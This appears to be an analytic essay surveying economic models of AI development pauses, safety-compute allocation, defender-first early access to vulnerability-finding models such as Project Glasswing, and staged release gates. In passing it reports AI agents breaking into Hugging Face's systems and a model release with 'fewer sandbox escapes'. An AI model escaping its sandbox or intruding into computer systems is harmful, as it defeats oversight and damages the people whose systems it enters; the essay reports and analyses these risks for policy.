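A pause helps only if it starts early, while the system the laboratory keeps is still fairly harmless. The two effects balance for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and a pause that starts at month 15 raises the probability by 7.7 points. The result also depends on the state hazard rising with capability. If the hazard were the same at every level, the pause would only add months of danger.

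Some critics fear that AI could leap forward when a pause ends. They call the unused compute that would drive this fast restart a compute overhang. Gan cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left idle under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

The disagreement is over how step hazard depends on speed. Gan assumes that it is proportional to speed. If a laboratory goes twice as fast, the step hazard per month doubles but the laboratory needs half as many months, so the total step hazard for that stretch stays the same while state hazard falls. But if a laboratory in a hurry has less time to test each system before building the next, every step becomes more dangerous. If step hazard grows with the square of speed and still matches Gan's figure on the full-speed path, the 12-month pause at the start adds about 0.29 of step hazard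 at zero yield, and the probability of catastrophe rises by nearly 3 percentage points instead of falling by almost 5. The pause breaks even when the exponent on speed is about 1.6. Nobody knows the real exponent, so I wouldn't count the faster restart as a benefit of pausing. A comparison of policies should include runs with an exponent above one.

### Restarting on the old schedule

A laboratory can also use the extra compute to avoid the rush. If it pauses for τ months and then wants to repeat the full-speed path, each level of capability arriving exactly τ months late, it needs a research share of only

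x = 0.50 · 2^(−τ/6)

After a year's pause, research compute is 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50, because the total is four times larger while the absolute amount used for research is the same as on the original path. The laboratory can give the remaining 87.5 percent to safety research or to customers.

Which restart is safer depends on the safety yield. At the fitted yield, a year's pause with safety research leaves a 20 percent probability of catastrophe if the laboratory restarts at full effort. The probability is 15 percent if the laboratory pauses at month 0 and then replays the old path, because safety knowledge has longer to grow. At zero yield, the replay raises the probability by 0.7 points, while the full-effort restart lowers it by almost 5 points (if step hazard is proportional to speed).

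A replay is also harder to enforce, because the limit on research must continue for 18 months after the pause, and a company would face pressure to catch up as soon as the ban on research ended. A simulation of "a twelve-month pause" that doesn't specify the restart would hide this difference.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* combines the replay with a more extreme pause. Under "learn-then-replay", the laboratory gives all its compute to safety research for 12 months. It then repeats the full-speed path, putting 12.5 percent of its compute into capability research and the rest into safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

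Gan designed this policy to meet two conditions: hazard never exceeds the ceiling of 0.0492 a month, and no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. Whether a laboratory can meet both depends on the safety yield. Without safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To reduce it to the ceiling, S must reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. At the fitted yield, a laboratory that does only safety research raises S by 0.236 a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 30. If the yield is below 0.57 of the fitted value, 30 months of only safety research isn't enough, so no rule can meet both conditions.

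Learn-then-replay keeps both if the yield is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. This policy needs more than the minimum yield because the laboratory is still advancing when it reaches the final system, so it has to control step hazard as well as state hazard. At 0.69, the first year adds 1.96 to S and the next 18 months add 2.78, which is just enough to hold the hazard at the ceiling in the last month. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at this yield and 2 percent at the full fitted yield. Gan has not found a policy that works for yields between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, but has not shown that none exists.

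In one gentler version, safety research returns to its usual 5 percent share after the first year, and customers get most of the compute during the replay. The laboratory then needs 1.08 times the fitted yield to stay under the ceiling. At the fitted yield, it would exceed the ceiling near the end, but the probability of catastrophe would be only 9 percent, compared with 64.5 percent under the rule that obeys the ceiling by slowing down. A government that cares about total risk should therefore check the total as well as whether the laboratory stayed under the monthly ceiling.

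The policy also relies on lessons from weak systems still applying to strong ones. If half of those lessons stop applying, learn-then-replay needs 1.07 times the fitted yield instead of 0.69 times. A laboratory would spend its year of learning on a system that has barely begun to improve itself, then depend on those lessons when its systems surpass human experts.

A government considering such a policy would most want to know the lowest safety yield it can't rule out. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Amodei argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. He may be right, but a government still wouldn't know whether the yield is closer to 0.5 or 0.7 of Gan's value, and in this scenario whether the promise is possible depends on that difference.

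### Who gives up the compute

A laboratory can also increase safety research without pausing, but it must then take the compute from customers or from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which source is better. Using the same model, Gan limits the value of services customers may lose and looks for the split of compute with the lowest probability of catastrophe.

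Extra compute for safety research reduces the hazard more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. When safety research has about 15 percent of compute, an extra unit reduces the hazard by 25 percent more. Taking compute from capability research delays new systems, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each one arrives. The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better systems and for the compute that becomes free when capability research is finished.

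The answer therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95 percent at the end, and they would lose a lot with every month of delay. The extra safety compute should then come from customers. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45 percent, and the extra safety compute should come from both customers and capability research. The answer changes from one to the other at 63.5 percent.

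That line depends on how compute is split at the start. If capability research begins with more than 64 percent of compute, taking a little away barely slows it, so it is the better source however much customers could use. Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement, in which paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining share, at least 73 percent, suggests taking the compute from capability research, but it also includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent. Estimates for OpenAI put research and development at about half of its compute spending in 2025, which would favour taking the compute from customers if they could use everything that becomes free later. The same rule could therefore suit one company and not the other.

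When the sacrifice is small, the timing of safety research matters more than where its compute comes from. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the 18 months, a constant safety share of about 15 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending more of the compute early lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. Under this schedule, the laboratory starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and reduces the share in steps to 5 percent by the halfway point of the capability scale. Early knowledge protects against more of the danger ahead, and customers lose less while the systems are still weak. Letting the laboratory also cut capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

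Once customers have given up about 30 percent of the value, each further unit of their compute is so valuable to them that taking compute from capability research sacrifices less, even if customers could use all the compute that becomes free at the end. The best schedules then slow capability research mainly at the beginning. The same reasoning favours an early pause, since a delay at the start gives knowledge more time to grow before every later system, while the current one is still relatively safe.

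## Modelling early access for defenders

A staged release only makes sense if users differ in how they use an AI model. The same model can help one person repair a program and another break into it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this difference as a cybersecurity game in which a laboratory with a new AI model chooses how long the people who defend software can use it before attackers can.

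### A race between a repair and an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker break in. By custom, a researcher who finds one tells the software's maker privately and waits about 90 days before publishing it, so that the maker can send users a repair, or patch. This works only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime, and if they need time to work out from the patch where the flaw was. AI weakens both conditions. It helps anyone find flaws easily, and it has cut the time needed to locate a flaw using the patch from days or weeks to hours. Landolt and colleagues therefore give defenders a head start through early access to the AI model instead.

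The defender-first model simulates 48 weeks and includes up to three software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take another nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to break in), and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit by studying the patch.

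Each side attempts one step on one flaw per week. The chance of success depends on the step and the side's AI model, except that shipping a finished patch always succeeds. GPT-5.1 simulated a panel of experts to estimate these chances. An attack does 1 unit of damage to the defender if no user has installed the patch, and the damage falls by a ninth for every week since the patch shipped.

The laboratory moves first and has three kinds of choice:

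1. Public release: both sides get the new AI model immediately.
2. A window of N weeks: the defender gets it immediately and the attacker N weeks later.
3. An embargo: neither side gets it during the 48 weeks.

During a window, the new AI model determines the defender's chances of success, while the previous one still determines the attacker's. Under the other two policies, both sides always have the same AI model.

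### Solving the game from the end

Landolt and colleagues solve the contest by backward induction, which means starting with the last week and working back to the first.

Suppose two weeks remain, the attacker has found a flaw but has no exploit yet, and the defender has a tested patch. In the last week, an attacker with an exploit will strike, and one without can no longer do any damage. The attacker therefore spends the week before trying to write the exploit. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's AI model of April 2026, this succeeds with probability 0.26. The expected damage is 0.26 if the defender does nothing. Shipping the patch gets it to a ninth of users by the last week and lowers the expected damage to 0.23, so the defender ships it. The situation is therefore worth −0.23 to the defender, and the program uses that number to find the best moves with three weeks left, then four, and so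 on back to the start.

Most situations are harder than this one because both players move at the same time and each player's best move may depend on the other's. The program then looks for the move, or random mix of moves, that gives the defender the best result against the attacker's strongest reply. Because one side's loss is the other's gain, this best result has exactly one value in every situation.

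The laboratory compares its options by

U(N) = u(N) − cN

Here u is the defender's welfare, which is minus the sum of the total damage and a small penalty for each action, and c is the laboratory's loss for each week it withholds the AI model from the public. Under an embargo, the laboratory bears this loss for all 48 weeks. Landolt and colleagues solve the whole game for every window length and for the embargo, then pick the option with the highest payoff.

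### Better AI for both sides

In the first experiment, both sides always have the same AI model, and Landolt and colleagues repeat the game with successively better models. From GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the attack frequency (roughly, the share of weeks in which the attacker strikes) rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changes, moving from −13.79 to −13.22. Attacks start earlier, but patches also arrive earlier and limit the damage from each attack.

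The average times for a single flaw help to explain this. A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives the average time for each side:

| AI models in use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides: GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Both sides: Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides: Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
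| Defender: Mythos Preview; attacker: Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Landolt and colleagues describe the attacker as the faster side, but their figures support this only for the newer AI models. With GPT-4o, the defender releases its patch first on average, though users still need nine weeks to install it. The attacker gains more from each improvement in the models because writing exploits has become easier more quickly than the defender's work has, and because the defender has more steps to complete.

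In the last row, the defender has the new AI model and the attacker has the previous one. The patch comes out a week and a half before the exploit instead of three weeks after it. In the full game, this raises welfare from −13.22 to −9.47 and lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.26.

For Mythos Preview, the best window in the game is 24 weeks. It raises welfare by 3.48 compared with public release and lowers the attack frequency to 0.27. The laboratory loses 0.05 for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total. It would lose another 1.2 by keeping the attacker on the old AI model for all 48 weeks, but this would add less than 0.3 to welfare because most of the patches are out by week 24. An embargo does worse because the laboratory loses as much as it would with the longest window and the defender gains no advantage.

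### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something similar with the real Mythos Preview. According to its launch statement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

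A 24-week window that opened that day would have closed on 22 September, but Anthropic set no closing date. It didn't plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to release AI models of similar strength once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. In October it moved the members into a programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply. The game includes neither a test like Glasswing's for ending the window, which depends on the safeguards, nor the restricted version that attackers would then get.

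The first results are consistent with defenders getting a head start. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found using Opus 4.6 on an earlier version.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did less well. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said that most of the 90 days had yet to pass, that its count probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic concluded that progress in security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them.

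The first reason no longer holds. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 disclosed flaws of all severities and 97 patches on the company's public dashboard in May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. Even if each patch had repaired a flaw disclosed by May, about 60 percent of the May flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. In the game, by contrast, the defender ships a patch after ten weeks on average.

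Outsiders have trouble checking even these numbers. Anthropic also publishes a list of individual findings, on which VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in early September. The dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), about missing details.

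A reported flaw may also turn out not to be real. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by October people at Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. In the game, every flaw the defender finds is real, so nobody has to sort through false reports first.

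The result depends heavily on which of the defender's tasks early access speeds up. Suppose Mythos Preview speeds up only the search for flaws, while the defender still writes and tests patches at the speed of Opus 4.6. The defender then ships a patch after 11.8 weeks on average, while an attacker with Opus 4.6 has an exploit after 11.7 weeks, so the defender has no head start despite having the better AI model. A modeller should solve the whole game again for this case, since comparing averages is not a substitute.

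Early access may still give a head start to organisations that repair their own code. Companies patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using another Anthropic product with the publicly available Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies not having to report flaws to volunteers and wait for fixes. A realistic simulation would therefore need at least two groups of defenders, one with staff to use the new AI model and one with a queue of reports to work through.

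It would also need defenders without access. Lawmakers and others argued in May that restricting access to the findings could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage, according to Quartz (2026). In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. The single defender in the game represents all these defenders and gets the new AI model on the first day.

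As with GPT-2, it is hard to tell how much harm the precaution prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities in public databases that it could attribute to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the others before attackers could use them, or attackers may never have wanted to use most of them.

### What the 24 weeks depend on

No public data show what a week's delay costs a laboratory, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs on an invented pair of AI models, found the range in which an intermediate window is best, and chose a value within it, 0.05. This choice is part of the reason the best window lies between zero and 48 weeks. For Mythos Preview, some window remains best at every cost they examined, but its length changes with the cost.

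A cost of 0.05 means that withholding the AI model for 20 weeks is as bad as one week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. If the cost were above 0.145, a 24-week window would be worse than immediate public release, though a shorter one might still help. But the cost could be much lower, because a laboratory can sell early access. After the free credits run out, Glasswing's members pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview.

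The best length for the window also depends on how many flaws the game contains. It is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two. Each additional flaw multiplies the number of situations the program has to solve, so Landolt and colleagues stop at three. Nobody knows the best length for the thousands of flaws in Glasswing if each player can still work on only one per week.

Another assumption is that the defender always sees how far the attacker has got. Landolt and colleagues regard this as cautious, because it makes the defender stronger than a real one under every policy. It could still exaggerate the benefit of early access, because the simulated defender can spend the head start on the flaw the attacker is working on, while a real defender may spend it on flaws that no attacker would have used.

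The game also covers only one release. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding vulnerabilities, in November. A laboratory with overlapping early-access windows might keep defenders permanently one AI model ahead of attackers, or it might reveal new vulnerabilities faster than defenders can patch the old ones. Landolt and colleagues leave repeated releases and competition between laboratories to later work.

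Within these limits, giving defenders some period of early access is best in 80 to 95 percent of runs when Landolt and colleagues vary the uncertain success rates. But the attacker in all these runs cannot use the model until the laboratory allows it, and a real attacker may find another AI model.

### Whom withholding delays

By May 2026, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed close to Mythos Preview on most parts of two academic tests of writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar AI models within 6 to 12 months.

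*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a model centred on such alternatives, in which withholding an AI model delays each of three groups only until that group finds an adequate substitute. Sophisticated attackers, such as criminal organisations with money and skill, can steal an AI model, copy it using its answers, or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is publicly available. The third group, the many defenders without special access, may have fewer ways to get a substitute.

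Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If attackers are faster, they have the capability for more time than defenders do under restricted access, with earlier years weighted more heavily than later ones.

Immediate open release removes these differences. The capability it adds for a group after t years, compared with restriction, is

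q · e^(−at)

where q is how useful the AI model is to the group and a is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. If the AI model is equally useful to both groups, release adds 0.50 of its full value to defenders after one year and 0.39 to sophisticated attackers, who would more often have had a substitute anyway. Opportunistic attackers get almost the full value, because they had little chance of finding one. The ordering can also reverse. If the AI model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release may add more to the attackers even when they find substitutes much faster.

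Substitutes also shorten defenders' head start in the defender-first model. If attackers find them at Commey's rate, they have one within 24 weeks in 35 percent of runs, and the average head start falls from 24 weeks to 19, though the laboratory still pays for all 24. Commey reports a finding by the British government's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are four to seven months behind comparable closed ones in cybersecurity. If attackers took 5.5 months on average to find a substitute, the midpoint of that range, the average head start would be 15 weeks. This is only an illustration, because Commey warns that the gap between release dates is not the time a particular attacker needs. To add substitutes to the game, a modeller would draw a random week for the attacker to find one, then upgrade the attacker in that week or at the end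 of the window, whichever comes first.

A window also has to be long enough for defenders to put protection in place. Commey calculates the probability that they do so before attackers find a substitute and before public release:

P = μ / (μ + a) · (1 − e^(−(μ + a)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, a is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the window's length in years. With Commey's μ of 2.5, a 24-week window succeeds 58 percent of the time. Extending it to a year raises this to 70 percent, and no window can exceed 72 percent. If defenders need a year on average instead of about five months, the 24-week window succeeds only 30 percent of the time. I think 30 percent is more realistic for volunteer maintainers, given the queue of unpatched flaws in Glasswing.

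Restrictions can also delay defenders who have paid for access. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems in July, it first tried AI models hosted by other companies. The models' safeguards blocked real attack commands, so the team ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. This is one case, and Commey points out that nobody compared the same work with and without the refusals.

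### Comparing four ways to release

Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, users reach the AI model only through its provider. The defender-first window gives it to selected defenders early and then publishes the weights, meaning the parameters, with safeguards. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, one with safeguards and one with few restrictions. For each policy, social welfare is

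W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the benefit of access, including useful work, privacy and competition, and H is harm. I is a one-time loss, mainly because nobody can recall published weights. The discount rate ρ, 0.35 a year, makes later years count for less.

Harm has two parts. One is misuse by opportunistic attackers. The other grows with the gap between what sophisticated attackers and defenders can do:

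Δ = Δ₀ + q_S · X_S − (q_D + ηR) · X_D

X_S and X_D are 1 once attackers and defenders, respectively, have the capability and 0 before, and q_S and q_D are its direct value to them. R is how many defenders the policy reaches, and η is how much they add by protecting different software and sharing the results. Δ₀ is the gap at the start. A large gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. This formula gives the small organisations outside Glasswing a value, which the other game cannot do because it has only one defender.

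With Commey's starting values, the defender-first window has the highest welfare, at −1.067, just ahead of open weights with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and open weights with few restrictions −1.955. The best window lasts 1.72 years, more than three times the 24 weeks in the defender-first model. Commey doesn't recommend that length, because it is close to the two-year maximum allowed and the starting values are illustrative assumptions.

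More useful are the conditions that change the order. Commey solves the model for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, and every policy wins in some of them:

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations won |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe opportunistic misuse; sophisticated attackers slow to find substitutes; small wider benefits from release | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Fairly high opportunistic misuse, but large benefits from eventual wide access | 31.3% |
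| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse; attackers quick to find substitutes; many independent defenders who add protection | 43.6% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | Very little misuse for safeguards to prevent | 6.8% |

The shares depend strongly on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Faster substitution by attackers always weakens the case for controlled access relative to open release, but if opportunistic misuse is bad enough, controlled access wins however quickly attackers substitute. It wins in only 2.5 percent of combinations across the lowest quarter of the misuse range, and in 38.2 percent across the highest quarter.

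This is also why safeguards can be worth adding to weights that anyone can download. A skilled attacker will remove them, but Commey assumes they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse while reducing the benefit to defenders by 13 percent. In the model, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the misuse they prevent outweighs the defensive work and other benefits lost.

A laboratory may also rank the policies differently from society. Landolt and colleagues worry that it will choose too short a window because the losses from delay fall on the laboratory itself. Commey describes the opposite danger, that a laboratory may restrict an AI model for longer than security requires because controlled access protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent. Both models should therefore include the laboratory's own gains and losses as separate inputs, since a choice that is profitable for the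 company may harm defenders and the public.

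## Widening use or reopening in stages

Early access gives defenders time to repair software. Staging is also meant to show how much harm an AI system does while few people are using it. How fast use should grow depends on how people discover the harm. Some harms appear only when many people use a system, while others become apparent over time, however few people use it.

Economists model both cases with the same piece of arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a system is harmful, and s the chance that a harmful system reveals itself within a given period. If the period passes without any sign of harm, the probability falls to

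p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

Suppose p, the chance that a system has a flaw, is 20 percent, and s, the chance that an existing flaw shows up in one period, is 50 percent. One period without a problem then lowers p to 11 percent. If people learn by waiting, s doesn't depend on whether anybody uses the system. If they learn by use, s grows with the number of users. Whether it is best to hold a system back or release it sooner can depend on which of these a model assumes.

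### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a planner who decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster but may cause a disaster, such as disinformation that harms democracy. The model assumes that people learn about this risk only by waiting. If a disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that they harm learning.

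A sector should switch when

gain today > p · r · η · L

Here p is the current probability that a disaster is coming, r is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. L is the discounted value of what the sector loses if it is stuck with the new technology after a disaster.

In their example, p starts at 20 percent, r is 5 percent a year and η is one half. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The new technology starts level with the old one and improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. Their equations imply that no sector should switch for the first 18 years, 3 percent should have switched by year 20, and 29 percent by year 30.

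If the new technology improves 1.8 points a year faster instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption is slower because a more powerful technology also does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it.

The 40 years is not a forecast, because much of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses little. If it started out 50 percent more productive, the same equations imply that about 12 percent of sectors would switch immediately and all of them within 29 years.

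If every sector can switch back to the old technology (η = 0), the case for delay disappears, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better. If the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead of slowing it. Acemoglu and Lensman also concede that early use might teach people about the risks, a possibility their model leaves out.

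Firms switch sooner than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, a disaster that costs society four times a sector's output costs the firm only twice that output. By year 30, firms have switched in 92 percent of sectors instead of 29 percent. A uniform tax would delay the switch in every sector but couldn't change the order in which sectors switch, so a social media platform that profits from disinformation might still switch early. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms in the less harmful sectors choose freely and the government bars the others from switching until a later date. A modeller can use the same rule to simulate reopening AI use sector by sector after a pause.

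### Learning by use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans (not the Li Gan of the pacing model) reverses the assumption about learning. A planner chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals x, the share of possible use that the planner allows, so nobody learns anything if there is no use.

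The next table applies this model to an invented example. Full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and a harmful system also causes damage of 4. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. In the last column, people learn by waiting instead and have a 50 percent chance of discovering the harm after one period.

| Probability of harm | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
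|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages in the last four columns are the best shares of use in the first period. At a 28 percent probability of harm, the expected damage is greater than the benefit, so a planner with nothing to learn would not allow the system at all. But if use is reversible and is the only way to learn, the planner should allow full use immediately. The first period brings an expected loss, but it shows whether the second is safe. If use is irreversible, 42 percent is a compromise between finding the harm and being unable to undo it. If waiting also reveals the harm, the planner should wait.

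The 2024 draft's threshold for reversible use has a minus sign where the payoffs give a plus, which makes immediate use look worthwhile at much higher probabilities of harm than the payoffs justify. Someone who builds this model should work from the payoffs, as the table does.

In this model, laboratory tests are a form of learning by waiting. They suit medicines and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. Gans argues that such tests miss harms from how people respond to AI. For example, a social media algorithm may cause no harm in a short trial but still change how people behave once everybody uses it.

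In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His two-period model gives little support for very small experiments, because a trial limited to 1 percent of possible use has only a 1 percent chance of revealing the harm. Whether small trials are worthwhile depends on how fast information grows with the number of users.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make this explicit. In their model, a trial with m users produces information with probability

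π = (m/κ)^a

where κ is the smallest number of users that guarantees an answer and a is between 0 and 1. Suppose κ is a million. A trial with 10,000 users has a 10 percent chance of producing information if a is 0.5, and a 63 percent chance if a is 0.1. A modeller should therefore try several values of a before recommending a small first stage.

They also ask who should decide. Developers in their model are more optimistic than the rest of society, and a regulator can't set a tax that corrects for their optimism because it can't see what they believe. Under the best policy, the regulator first either permits release or requires a trial with limited users, then uses the trial results to permit wide release or withdraw the system.

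### A cap that follows the evidence

Real developers learn about a technology both by scaling it up and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns in both ways and can't scale the technology back down. The firm cares less than society about harm, or gains more than society does from success, and the regulator may know less than the firm.

Under the proposed adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps the scale of the technology and revises the cap as it learns. It sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows now. It might allow 1 million users by month 3 and 5 million by month 6, with the second number depending on what happens before then. The firm may expand more slowly than the cap allows, but not faster.

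The regulator doesn't need to know why a firm stays below the cap. If a firm that cares relatively little about harm has learned something worrying enough to hold back, society would want to hold back too if it knew the same thing. On average, society therefore does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns.

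They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to replace it later. A schedule of fixed dates would not be time-consistent. If the regulator promises wide release in month 6 but sees serious harm in month 4, it will want to break its promise. A firm that expects the regulator to change its mind may also act to influence the next rule.

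The result could reverse if the firm were more cautious than society, for example because it would pay for most of the harm and receive little of the benefit. The firm's hesitation would then no longer show that society should hesitate, and a cap couldn't speed the firm up.

The cap in this model also never falls, because the firm can't undo what it has done. That assumption fits an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, but it fits less well when a company runs the AI model on its own servers and can withdraw it within minutes. A simulation of that case needs a rule for lowering the cap, and the two proofs don't cover it.

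Koh and Sanguanmoo think the six-month pause proposed in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had caused no significant harm and scaling had taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An adaptive cap could have responded to the break-in by rising more slowly or not at all.

### Building a stage gate

A stage gate turns these ideas into a rule that a program can run. It specifies how much use each stage allows, how long to observe it, how many incidents are acceptable, what happens next, and when to go back. The numbers in this example are invented:

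| Stage | Uses needed | Minimum time | Serious incidents allowed | Highest plausible incident rate after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selected testers | 30,000 | 2 months | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2. Approved businesses | 300,000 | 3 months | 1 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 3. Paying customers | 3 million | 6 months | 10 | 1 in 177,000 |

The last column is the 95 percent upper bound for a stage that just passes. The system moves to the next stage only when it meets all three conditions. If incidents exceed the limit, the system goes back one stage, and the count restarts after the developer makes repairs. A single catastrophic incident closes every stage. The developer and regulator have to define a serious incident beforehand, for instance as any unauthorised entry into a real computer system, because they will disagree once an incident happens.

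Developers can use the same gate to reopen training after a pause, substituting attempts at training tasks for uses. Anthropic used some of these parts when it reopened its higher-risk environments in August, but it published no number of incidents that would lead it to close them again.

A gate can also be too strict. Suppose society accepts one incident in 200,000 uses, and the system is exactly that safe. The second stage will then produce 1.5 incidents on average, and the system will fail the gate 44 percent of the time. A system with one incident in 50,000 uses will pass only 2 percent of the time. Allowing more incidents would hold back fewer safe systems but pass more unsafe ones. A modeller should calculate both error rates before comparing a gate with other policies.

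Stages may also take longer than planned because people may not use a system even when they are allowed to. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a limited pilot or wait. Rapid progress can make pilots more valuable while giving the firm a reason to postpone full deployment. A simulation that assumes a fixed number of uses per month will leave out these effects.

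### What a stage without incidents shows

If each use causes an incident with probability q, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no incident in n uses is (1 − q)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of q at which this chance is 5 percent. It is approximately

q = 3/n

If 30,000 uses pass without an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 100,000 incidents. The true rate may be far lower, but the first stage is too small to establish that. To lower the bound to one incident in a billion uses, the developer would need 3 billion uses without an incident, three times as many as in the wider release itself.

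If each stage has ten times as many uses as the last, a stage of any size without incidents is still compatible with 30 incidents in the next. That may be acceptable if the incidents are wrong answers on tax forms, but not if they are break-ins at hospitals.

Small stages are almost useless for measuring rare catastrophes. If a system causes a catastrophe once in every 10 million uses, 30,000 uses have a 99.7 percent chance of passing without one, but a billion uses would cause a hundred on average. Adding even a few million test uses would hardly help.

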